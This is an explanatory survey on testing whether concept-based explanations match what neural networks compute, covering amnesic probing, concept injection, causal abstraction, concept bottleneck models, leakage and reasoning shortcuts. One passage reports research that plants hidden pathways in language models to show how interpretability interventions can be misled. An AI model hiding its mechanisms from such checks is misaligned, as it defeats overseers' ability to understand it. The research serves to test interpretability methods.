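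The score also depends on the counterexamples used to train the vector. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) calls the choice of counterexamples "rather arbitrary" and describes attacks designed to push the score towards 0 or 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) separates two sources of randomness, the pictures under test and the vector. Averaging over many vectors reduces the randomness from the vector, but it can't correct a bias that all the vectors share, such as a pasture in every set of horse pictures.

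### Removing a concept

A larger intervention erases the concept from the activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues call their version amnesic probing:

1. Train a linear detector for the concept on a layer's activations.
2. Remove the detector's direction v, scaled to length 1, from every list of activations z by computing z′ = z − (v · z)v.
3. Train a new detector on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear detector does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
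4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare its outputs with the originals.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1), then v · z = 2 and z′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now v · z′ = 0, as it is for every point projected this way, so the first detector can no longer distinguish between them.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The study removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions, because any large change to the activations can make predictions worse. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

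| Property | Detector accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
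| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Detectors found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Parts of speech clearly mattered, since removing them hurt performance far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, detector accuracy had almost no correlation with importance, although six properties are too few to establish much.

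Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for this is weak. BERT's activations at this layer are lists of 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and removing as many random directions was almost as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target words hidden from BERT, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.7%.

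Removal shows what the network would output if it had no information about freight. Someone checking a justification more often wants to know what it would output if it had detected freight, or had detected that there was none.

### Injecting a concept

Networks built to decide through named concepts have a value for each concept that a user can overwrite. An ordinary network has no such value, so de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, look for neurons that behave like one. They had described an early version of the method in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023). It has three steps:

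1. **Score the neurons.** Run pictures with and without the concept through the network, and measure how well each neuron's activations separate the two groups. The best of the three scores they tried is 1 − ∫ min(f₊, f₋), where f₊ and f₋ are the curves showing how the neuron's activations are distributed with and without the concept. It is 1 if the curves do not overlap and 0 if they are identical.
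2. **Choose the neurons.** Keep every neuron that scores above a threshold. To set the threshold, lower it gradually until 15 more neurons bring no improvement on a small validation set.
3. **Compute two values for each chosen neuron.** One is its median activation for pictures with the concept, and the other is its median for pictures without it.

The test injects "has a reinforced car" into a picture of a train without one by running the picture through the network and setting each chosen neuron to its median activation for pictures with the concept. To inject the concept's absence, it uses the median for pictures without the concept. The picture and the network's weights stay the same.

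They tested this on the type A network, using 200 pictures that fit each concept and 200 that didn't. The relevant concepts had good neurons, with the top 20 for each scoring between 0.87 and 0.96 on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.67 for the non-relevant concepts. Depending on the concept, they chose 10 to 40 of the network's roughly 2 million neurons, mostly in the dense layers.

A reasoner used the ontology to infer how each injection should affect the output. For example, a train with a passenger car and no reinforced car is not type A, but adding a reinforced car makes it a war train, so the output should change to "yes". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite sorted the test pictures into four sets by whether they injected a concept's presence or absence and whether the output should change. The table gives the share of pictures with the expected output.

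| Concept | Neurons | Presence, no change expected | Presence, change expected | Absence, no change expected | Absence, change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Has a reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The sets without an expected change can expose an injection that simply forces the output to "yes". This matters especially here because the researchers set the threshold by checking whether injections produced the expected outputs, so they could have ended up with neurons that encode the network's answer rather than the concept. This is hard to rule out for war trains, because every war train is type A and injecting the concept should always produce a "yes". It is less plausible for reinforced cars.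 Injecting that concept should switch the output to "yes" if the train has a passenger car but leave it at "no" if the train carries only freight, and the injections nearly always had the expected effect.

Injection can also help to diagnose mistakes. For some pictures, the type A network had wrongly output "no" and a mapping network had failed to detect a reinforced car that was there. Injecting the reinforced car concept corrected 96.1% of these outputs, and the equivalent figure for passenger cars was 98.7%.

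The method also worked on photographs of German traffic signs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a network to distinguish four kinds: road closed, other prohibitions, the end of all restrictions and the end of a specific restriction. Adding a black band to a "road closed" sign, for instance, should turn it into "end of all restrictions". Across the four test sets, the output was as expected for 94.7% to 100% of pictures with "black band" (43 neurons) and 91.4% to 99.3% with "black symbol" (148 neurons). De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest that symbols need more neurons because symbols vary more.

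De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's last test used MobileNetV2, a ready-made classifier, and the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed in the ImageNet collection of photographs. The network recognised the breed in 70% of the validation pictures. Accuracy fell to 36% when they covered the dogs' faces, then rose to 64% when they injected "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 neurons. The output evidently depends on the face, since covering it lowers accuracy. The recovery is weaker evidence that the 109 neurons represent a face, because activating neurons that represent the whole breed would have the same effect. Injecting the face while showing the network other breeds, or injecting a tail for comparison, would help distinguish these possibilities, but they report no such test.

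### Empty trains and passenger cars

Passenger cars had the lowest figures in the train table, so de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite examined how the network relates this concept to empty trains. They injected one concept and used a mapping network to check whether the other changed. Both mapping networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary pictures.

- They injected "empty train" into 1,000 trains with passenger cars. In 95.6% of cases, the passenger-car detector switched from "present" to "absent".
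- They injected "has a passenger car" into 1,000 empty trains. The empty-train detector switched to "absent" in only 2% of cases.

In the ontology, if no empty train has a passenger car, then no train with a passenger car is empty. A reasoner can use this relation in either direction, but a network needs weights that carry the effect each way. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite conclude that the type A network had learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a passenger car rules out an empty train. Training did little to teach it the second part, because no picture shows an empty train with a passenger car.

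The detectors may account for some of the asymmetry. A mapping network takes many activations as input, possibly including the ones the researchers overwrote. The passenger-car detector could have learned that active "empty train" neurons mean no passenger car. If so, the 95.6% partly reflects what the detector learned. There is still some independent evidence that the relation is missing, because de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite traced the weaker passenger-car results to its absence, and those results concern the main network's own output.

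A logical justification can therefore use a relation that the network lacks. Suppose the type A network outputs "no" and a reasoner derives this partly from the premise that a train with a passenger car is not empty. The derivation is valid and the premise is true, but the step that uses the premise probably doesn't correspond to anything the network computed.

### Testing a whole rule

A network's output may depend on length and on freight without combining them as the ontology does. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple set of rules matches a network's computation. Each variable in the rules corresponds to part of the network's activations, and changing the variable must affect the rules' output in the same way that the corresponding change to the activations affects the network's output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability,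 the attempt to work out the algorithms inside neural networks.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, in which they copy part of the activations from one input's run into another's. Take the rule

TypeB = Passenger or (Long and Freight)

and two pictures. The base picture shows a long train with only empty wagons, and the source picture shows a short train with two freight wagons. Neither is type B. If certain activations represent Freight, copying them from the source run into the base run should give the network a long freight train, and the output should switch to "yes". This is a demanding test because the network answers "no" to both pictures, so the "yes" can't simply have come along with the copied activations.

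The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = interchanges after which the rule and the network give the same output / all interchanges tested

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful a set of rules is to a network. Unlike fidelity, this measure compares the rules and the network after a change to their internal states. For example, both traffic-signal rules from the previous section agree with the network on every ordinary picture, but if the network uses only the bottom signals, changing its activations for the top ones should not affect its output.

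A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS). It looks for a rotation R of the activations after which a few coordinates behave like the variable. If D is a matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I is the identity matrix, the new activations are

z_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rz_base + DRz_source]

The program adjusts R until the network's outputs after these swaps match the rule's as often as possible. The researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

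Tests of this general kind go back at least to 2020, when Vig and colleagues traced gender bias through the layers of a language model (cited in Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*). More recent work tries to get more than one overall score from the test. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the results for pairs of inputs to separate the inputs on which a rule matches the network from those on which it fails. This separation is useful because an IIA of 90% might mean occasional errors everywhere, or it might mean that the rule works for freight trains and fails for most passenger trains. A person who gets a justification for one picture needs to know whether the rule matches the network on that picture.

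One can also test a rule by changing the input. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) start from a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign", with detectors supplying "red" and "octagonal". They search for the smallest change to an image that breaks the rule, so that the detectors still report a red octagon but the network no longer reports a stop sign. A rule that fails after a barely visible change is a poor description of how the network behaves, even if it holds on every test image. But the change may have caused an error in a detector rather than in the network, and the broken rule doesn't show which.

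### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two activations, and real inputs always give points within a circle of radius r around the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because its distance from the origin is √2 · r, or about 1.41r. They prove that the same eventually happens with almost any shape, and they found shifted activations with three common methods on real networks.

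Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the shift d satisfies Wd = 0, then W(z + d) = Wz and the shift has no effect. Other shifts can activate a pathway that is inactive on all real inputs. The output may then change as the researcher expected, but through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this could mislead researchers. They planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test sentences, so Liu and Chen could switch them off and see which interventions had depended on them. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on the planted pathways, provided that the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.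 In that case, a high IIA is not evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

In the pronoun task, two common measures of how far altered activations are from natural ones did worse than chance at catching such cases, because the misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did. Liu and Chen instead restrict later neurons to their ranges in normal runs with the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when individual neurons had left their ranges, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

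In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron was within its normal range but the combination of values was unnatural.

Concept injection sets each chosen neuron to a median value, which is normal for that neuron, but the combination of values may not be normal. Injecting a passenger car into an empty train creates a state that no train picture should produce, so the 2% result may be weak evidence of how the network ordinarily operates. Injecting a reinforced car into a train with a passenger car is safer, since many real pictures contain both.

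Grant and colleagues suggest penalising interventions during training for moving away from natural activations, as a partial remedy. Liu and Chen tried a related penalty on GPT-2, a small language model. In the pronoun task, it cut the share of DAS successes that depended on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But DAS still found the planted pathways when they prevented it from using the model's genuine mechanism.

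### Edits that change other concepts too

An edit can also change concepts that often occur with the intended one. If most of the sample pictures with freight show long trains, neurons that respond to length will distinguish pictures with freight from those without it quite well. The method may then choose those neurons, and injecting "freight" would also inject length.

Concept vectors have a similar problem. In the skin-cancer experiments of Rane and colleagues, one classifier had learned to rely on the microscope artifact but was trained on pictures without timestamps. One vector-based score for the timestamp still ranged from 0.5% to 11%, depending on how often the artifact and the timestamp appeared together in the test pictures.

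The best protection is to use sample pictures in which the concepts vary independently. Test sets in which the output should stay the same also help. For type B, injecting freight into a short train without passengers should leave the answer at "no", so a switch to "yes" would suggest that the injection had also added length.

Elazar and colleagues checked the removal differently, by giving BERT the erased property back as an extra input and retraining its final layers. For five of the six properties, accuracy then reached at least 92.7%, close to or above the original 94%. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so removing them had evidently destroyed other information too. A full recovery is less conclusive evidence that nothing else was lost, because retraining may compensate for other losses.

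### Backup pathways

If a network carries the same information in two places, changing one may not affect the output. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 1 for freight trains and the network answers "yes" when a₁ + a₂ > 0.5. Setting either one alone to 0 leaves the answer at "yes", so a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on freight. In language models, later parts of the network sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. Liu and Chen warn that self-repair makes their own estimates imprecise.

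A test can account for redundant copies of a concept in the network by changing them all at once. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore look for every neuron that is sensitive to the concept, although a detector needs only a few. When they set the sensitivity threshold too high and left out some of those neurons, the output tended to stay the same. Setting it too low also made the results worse, because the method changed neurons that had little to do with the concept.

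An intervention that has no effect is therefore hard to interpret. The concept may be irrelevant, or the researchers may have missed a copy of it or looked in the wrong layer. Elazar and colleagues, for example, suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

### Several accounts of one network

Even a perfect score on these tests may not identify a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exactly one of A and B". There are many ways to do this, including these two:

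- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 159 ways to match two candidate algorithms to the neurons with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. It also found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. Larger networks had more possible explanations, and fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer possible explanations, but usually still more than one.

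Méloux and colleagues point out that several accounts may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control the network. For a logical justification, it matters if the accounts differ over the concepts or relations that the justification names. If the output depends on freight in every account that fits, a person can rely on that dependence without knowing which account is right.

The problem becomes much worse if the match between rule and network can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Roughly, if every input leaves distinct activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and write in activations that produce the right answer. The match then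 comes from the map's computation rather than the network's.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. In their task, a language model given text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". With complex maps, they got an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS, came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

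Restricting the search to linear maps therefore makes the test informative again, but it assumes that the network stores its concepts linearly, which may not be true of some networks. Choosing the size of a concept detector involves the same trade-off. A similar control is to run the whole search on an untrained network and measure how much lower the score is.

Concept injection is less flexible because it sets neurons to fixed medians and tunes only the threshold. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected one concept at a time, and of the train networks they used only the one for type A, so their results do not show whether the type B network combines length and freight as the ontology does.

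## Networks built to decide through named concepts

The methods so far test whether a finished network's output depends on a concept. A developer can instead build in that dependence by training a network to predict named concepts from a picture, such as "long train" and "freight train", and computing the output from those predictions alone. The predicted values then produce the output, but the concepts justify it only if each value represents the concept it is named after.

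### Concept bottleneck models

The standard design dates back to at least 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook the early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with modern networks. Their model computes an output y from a picture x in two steps:

y = f(g(x))

The concept network g turns the picture into one number per concept, and the final stage f turns those numbers into the output. To build one, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have as many neurons as there are concepts, and trains each neuron to match its concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

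- **Independent:** g learns to predict concepts from pictures, and f separately learns to predict the output from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** f and g learn together by minimising the output error plus λ times the concept error. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an ordinary network.

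A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it and let f recompute the output. For example, if g predicts a bone spur on a knee x-ray but the radiologist recognises it as a flaw in the image, the radiologist can set "bone spur" to absent. A bottleneck model has a named unit for each concept, so the user doesn't have to search for the right neurons, as they would in an ordinary network.

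Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Results for the knee x-rays are root-mean-square errors on an arthritis grade from 0 to 3.

| Model | Knees: error in grade | Birds: misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
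| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Radiologists use the 10 knee concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so a model restricted to them loses very little information. On the knee task, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The bottleneck models predicted concepts more accurately than linear detectors trained on the ordinary network's activations, with an error rate of about 3% on the bird attributes compared with 9%.

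To simulate corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best because its final stage had learned from true values. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, because its final stage had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts very well.

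Correcting a concept changes a value in the network, not the patient's condition, so it can show what the network's output depends on rather than what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value for "swelling" could still improve the predicted grade, because the network uses that value to make the prediction.

They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own kind of scene in training and a different one in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. Relying on concepts reduced the errors, but the bottleneck models still misclassified about half the birds, so they were evidently still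 using the background.

### The price in accuracy and labels

The original method needs a label for every concept in every training picture, about 1.3 million labels for the birds. The mapping networks for the trains needed only 1,000 labels per concept. Developers can avoid most hand labelling by using CLIP, which turns each concept's name into a vector, as Lee and colleagues describe. A program can then score how well a picture matches the name.

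These cheaper models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026). They also need concepts that someone can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the domain, which rules out many specialised tasks. The labels this model produces can also be wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that large pretrained models misidentify even some basic visual concepts.

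Much of the lost accuracy comes from incomplete lists of concepts. A list is complete for a task if the picture adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. When Espinosa Zarlenga used fewer concepts for the bird images, accuracy fell, and it fell more for independently trained models, whose final stage learns only from true concept values.

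One way to recover the accuracy is to give each concept more room. A concept embedding model predicts two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It passes the mixture

p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

to the final stage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, report that these models frequently match ordinary networks in accuracy and that many researchers regard them as the state of the art. But v⁺ and v⁻ come from the picture and can hold a great deal besides the concept. Parisini and colleagues found that this extra information was the main source of the models' performance. The accuracy gap can therefore close because the bottleneck has widened.

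### Leakage

Researchers call this leakage. A concept score leaks if it carries information that the concept itself does not. A single number is enough for this to happen. Suppose two concepts are independent of each other, each is present in half of the pictures, and the correct output is "c₁ or c₂". A jointly trained network might give c₁ these scores:

| c₁ | c₂ | Correct output | Score for c₁ |
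|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.9 |
| Present | Present | Yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score always correctly indicates whether c₁ is present. But scores of 0.1 and 0.4, which both mean c₁ is absent, also indicate different outputs, and the final stage can use that difference. A user who sees that c₁ is absent and confirms this by setting the score to exactly 0 might therefore change a correct "yes" to "no".

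The usual measures of leakage rely on mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. The concept–task leakage of concept i is

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true value and y the correct output. In the table, the true value of c₁ gives 0.31 bits about the output. The score gives 0.81 bits, which is all there is to know, so 0.5 bits have leaked. Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess in what concepts reveal about one another.

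Parisini and colleagues trained models on an "or" task like this one. When the concept error had a low weight, the scores for c₁ were distributed more like the output than like the concept. They also describe a more serious case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy through concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. In training, the model may learn to encode information about spread in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then overwrite that information.

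*Measuring What Matters* compares four designs, using concepts that a program had discovered and one training run for each:

| Design | Concept–task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) attributes the low leakage score in the last row to ECBM predicting the output from the image rather than from its concepts. The prediction therefore doesn't require the concept scores to carry extra information. A low leakage score is meaningful only if the model predicts the output from the concepts.

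Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage scores strongly predict how well a model responds to corrections. Measuring leakage is still somewhat delicate because it requires estimating mutual information between continuous scores. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and found that its stability depends on the classifier used for the estimate.

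The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 and train the final stage independently on true concept values. In the "or" example, 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0, so the extra information is lost. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) offers a less drastic option. An ordinary bottleneck model only has to predict the concept from its internal representation, which places no limit on what else the representation contains. The paper's "minimal" models must also predict the representation from the concept, which discourages extra information in the representation.

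Espinosa Zarlenga thinks eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck loses accuracy, and some leakage is "benign" if the model still responds properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes keeping leakage benign by training the model to be accurate when a user has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga answers the complaint that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning by arguing that, when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

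The argument is reasonable if the aim is an accurate model that accepts corrections. It is a weak defence of the model's justifications, because a strict model can be inaccurate and still have a complete explanation. For example, a model without the concept "scales" might classify a snake as a worm because it is long and has no legs. Those are poor reasons, but they fully explain the output. In a leaky model, the named concepts explain only part of the output.

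Rounding also doesn't ensure that g uses the right part of the picture. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, examined which parts of the input affected the concept predictions and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful. The bird labels encourage this because Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority attributes of its species, so a crow is labelled black-winged even if its wings are hidden. The concept network can recognise a crow by its beak and infer the black wings. The final stage then infers "crow" from the wings, which repeats the flagpole problem that the network was supposed to avoid.

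### Logic-explained networks

Even without leakage, the final stage may be hard to interpret. In their knee model, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer neural network for this stage, so a user could see the concepts but not how the model combined them. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of networks that take concepts as input and produce a logical formula along with each prediction. A developer can place one on top of a concept network, use it alone when the data already consist of concepts, or train it to imitate another network.

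A version from the same year, in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), works like this for one output class:

1. For each concept j, add up the absolute values of the weights leading out of it. Call the total γⱼ.
2. Convert the totals into relevance scores, exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), where γₘₐₓ is the largest total and τ is a setting. The most relevant concept scores 1. Multiply each concept's value by its relevance before passing it on.
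3. During training, penalise the network for spreading relevance over many concepts.
4. After training, keep only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5. Round their values to 0 or 1, and list each combination in the data next to the network's answer.
5. Turn every combination with the answer "yes" into a formula, join the formulas with "or", and simplify.

With totals of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5 and τ = 1, the relevance scores are 1, 0.90 and 0.08, so the formula uses the first two concepts. If these are "long train" and "freight train" and the network outputs "yes" only when both are present, the formula is LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain.

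Formulas can reveal flaws in the training data. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example "snow and tree if and only if wolf", which would suggest that all the wolves in the training images were photographed in winter. Barbiero and colleagues report that their networks were as accurate as ordinary networks in four case studies and more accurate than other interpretable models.

The formula approximates what the network computes. The network receives unrounded values, so it can give different answers for (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), which both become (0, 1) in the list. A concept with a relevance of 0.4 is left out of the formula but still enters the network at 40% of its strength. To keep the formula for a whole class short, the program adds the most common combinations first and stops when accuracy on validation data no longer improves. The fidelity of a logic-explained network's formula therefore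 needs to be measured, as with the rules that DL-Learner induced for the trains, although training pushes the network towards something a short formula can express.

### Rules as the final stage

A developer who already has an ontology can use its rules as the final stage, so that nobody needs to extract a formula. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic. A well-known one, DeepProbLog, adds up the probability of every combination of concepts that gives the output under the rules:

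P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), over all combinations c from which the rules derive y

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the concept network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The car can go only if both are absent, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. The number of combinations of present and absent concepts doubles with each added concept, but DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a more compact form that often makes it manageable to sum the combinations' probabilities.

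A system of this kind uses its rules in every decision, so axiom pinpointing on its premises would identify rules that the final stage had applied, rather than rules that happen to fit. Not every neuro-symbolic system works this way. The Semantic Loss, for example, uses the rules only during training, to penalise inconsistent predictions. The trained network then predicts the output directly, so the output can violate the rules.

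DeepProbLog can also be trained without concept labels, but the rules it then relies on often can't force each concept into its proper role. Developers can train the whole system on only pictures and output labels because the sum changes smoothly with the concept probabilities, which lets training trace an error in the output back to the concept network.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network applies correct rules to the wrong concepts and still gets the right outputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* introduced the term in 2023, and Marconato and several co-authors have since worked out the theory. In their driving example, the concept network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car stops when it should, so training never corrects the mistake. But if an ambulance that may run red lights in an emergency uses the same concept network, it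 will drive on when there are people in the road.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two digits is the cleanest example. A model sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and must output 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The rule is fixed and correct, and the training data contain only pictures and outputs. Suppose the concept network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | Correct output | Digits as read | Model's output |
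|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Swapping both digits never changes whether they match. The table covers all possible cases, so more training data with output labels could not expose the error. For a picture of 0 and 1, the model's justification would be that the first digit is 1, the second is 0, and different digits give an output of 1. Both facts about the digits are false, although the derivation is valid and its conclusion is correct.

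Interventions wouldn't expose the error either. If a researcher changes the model's value for the first digit, the output flips as the rule predicts, because it depends on that value. Only a comparison with the true digits can show that the value has the wrong name.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formula for counting shortcuts. Let β(c) be the output that the rules give for concept values c, and let α be a map from true concept values to the ones the network reports. Then

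number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c in the training data) − 1

The 1 is for the correct map. If one network reads both XOR digits together, it can report either of two pairs for each of the four true pairs without changing the output. That makes 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately, only the swap is left. With addition instead of XOR even the swap fails, because 0 + 0 would become 2. (The formula counts maps that always report the same values for the same true concepts. A model can also mix several shortcuts.)

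The train example has the same weakness. A model that applies the type B axioms and learns only from type B labels could turn its "passenger train" value on for exactly the type B trains and never turn "freight train" on. Its type B answers would all be correct, but it would justify its answer for a long freight train by calling it a passenger train.

These shortcuts also occur in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to add two handwritten digits, using training data that included every pair of digits. They kept only the models that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut, depending on the kind of model.

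### Remedies and what they achieved

Making the network read each digit separately reduced the figure to 0% for addition and for the XOR of three binary digits, where swapping every 0 and 1 would reverse the answer. But this method can't rule out the swap for the XOR of two digits, and it requires inputs that divide neatly into separate objects.

Even for addition, reading each digit separately was not enough to learn the digits correctly when the training data left out most pairs. Marconato and colleagues trained models on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits. Adding some concept labels left the digit score at 0.1. Combining those labels with a penalty for using too few of the possible digits raised it to 88.0,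 and also requiring the model to reconstruct the picture raised it to 96.2. Reconstruction prevents a network from merging two digits into one, but it can't stop the network from swapping them, because swapped digits are just as easy to redraw.

Training on several tasks worked better where a suitable second task existed. On a small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits after learning addition, 37.6 after learning multiplication, and 99.8 after learning both together, since hardly any misreadings of the digits give both the correct sum and the correct product. The choice of second task matters because some tasks can leave shortcuts in place. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives an example in which asking whether the first digit is larger removes one shortcut but leaves another.

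Results on real driving scenes, with four possible actions and 21 concepts, were less encouraging. These are DeepProbLog's F1 scores:

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3, so a developer looking only at the action scores would have picked the model in the second row. A concept score near 60 is still poor for a system whose justifications would mention pedestrians, and some of the labels were wrong, particularly those needed for left turns.

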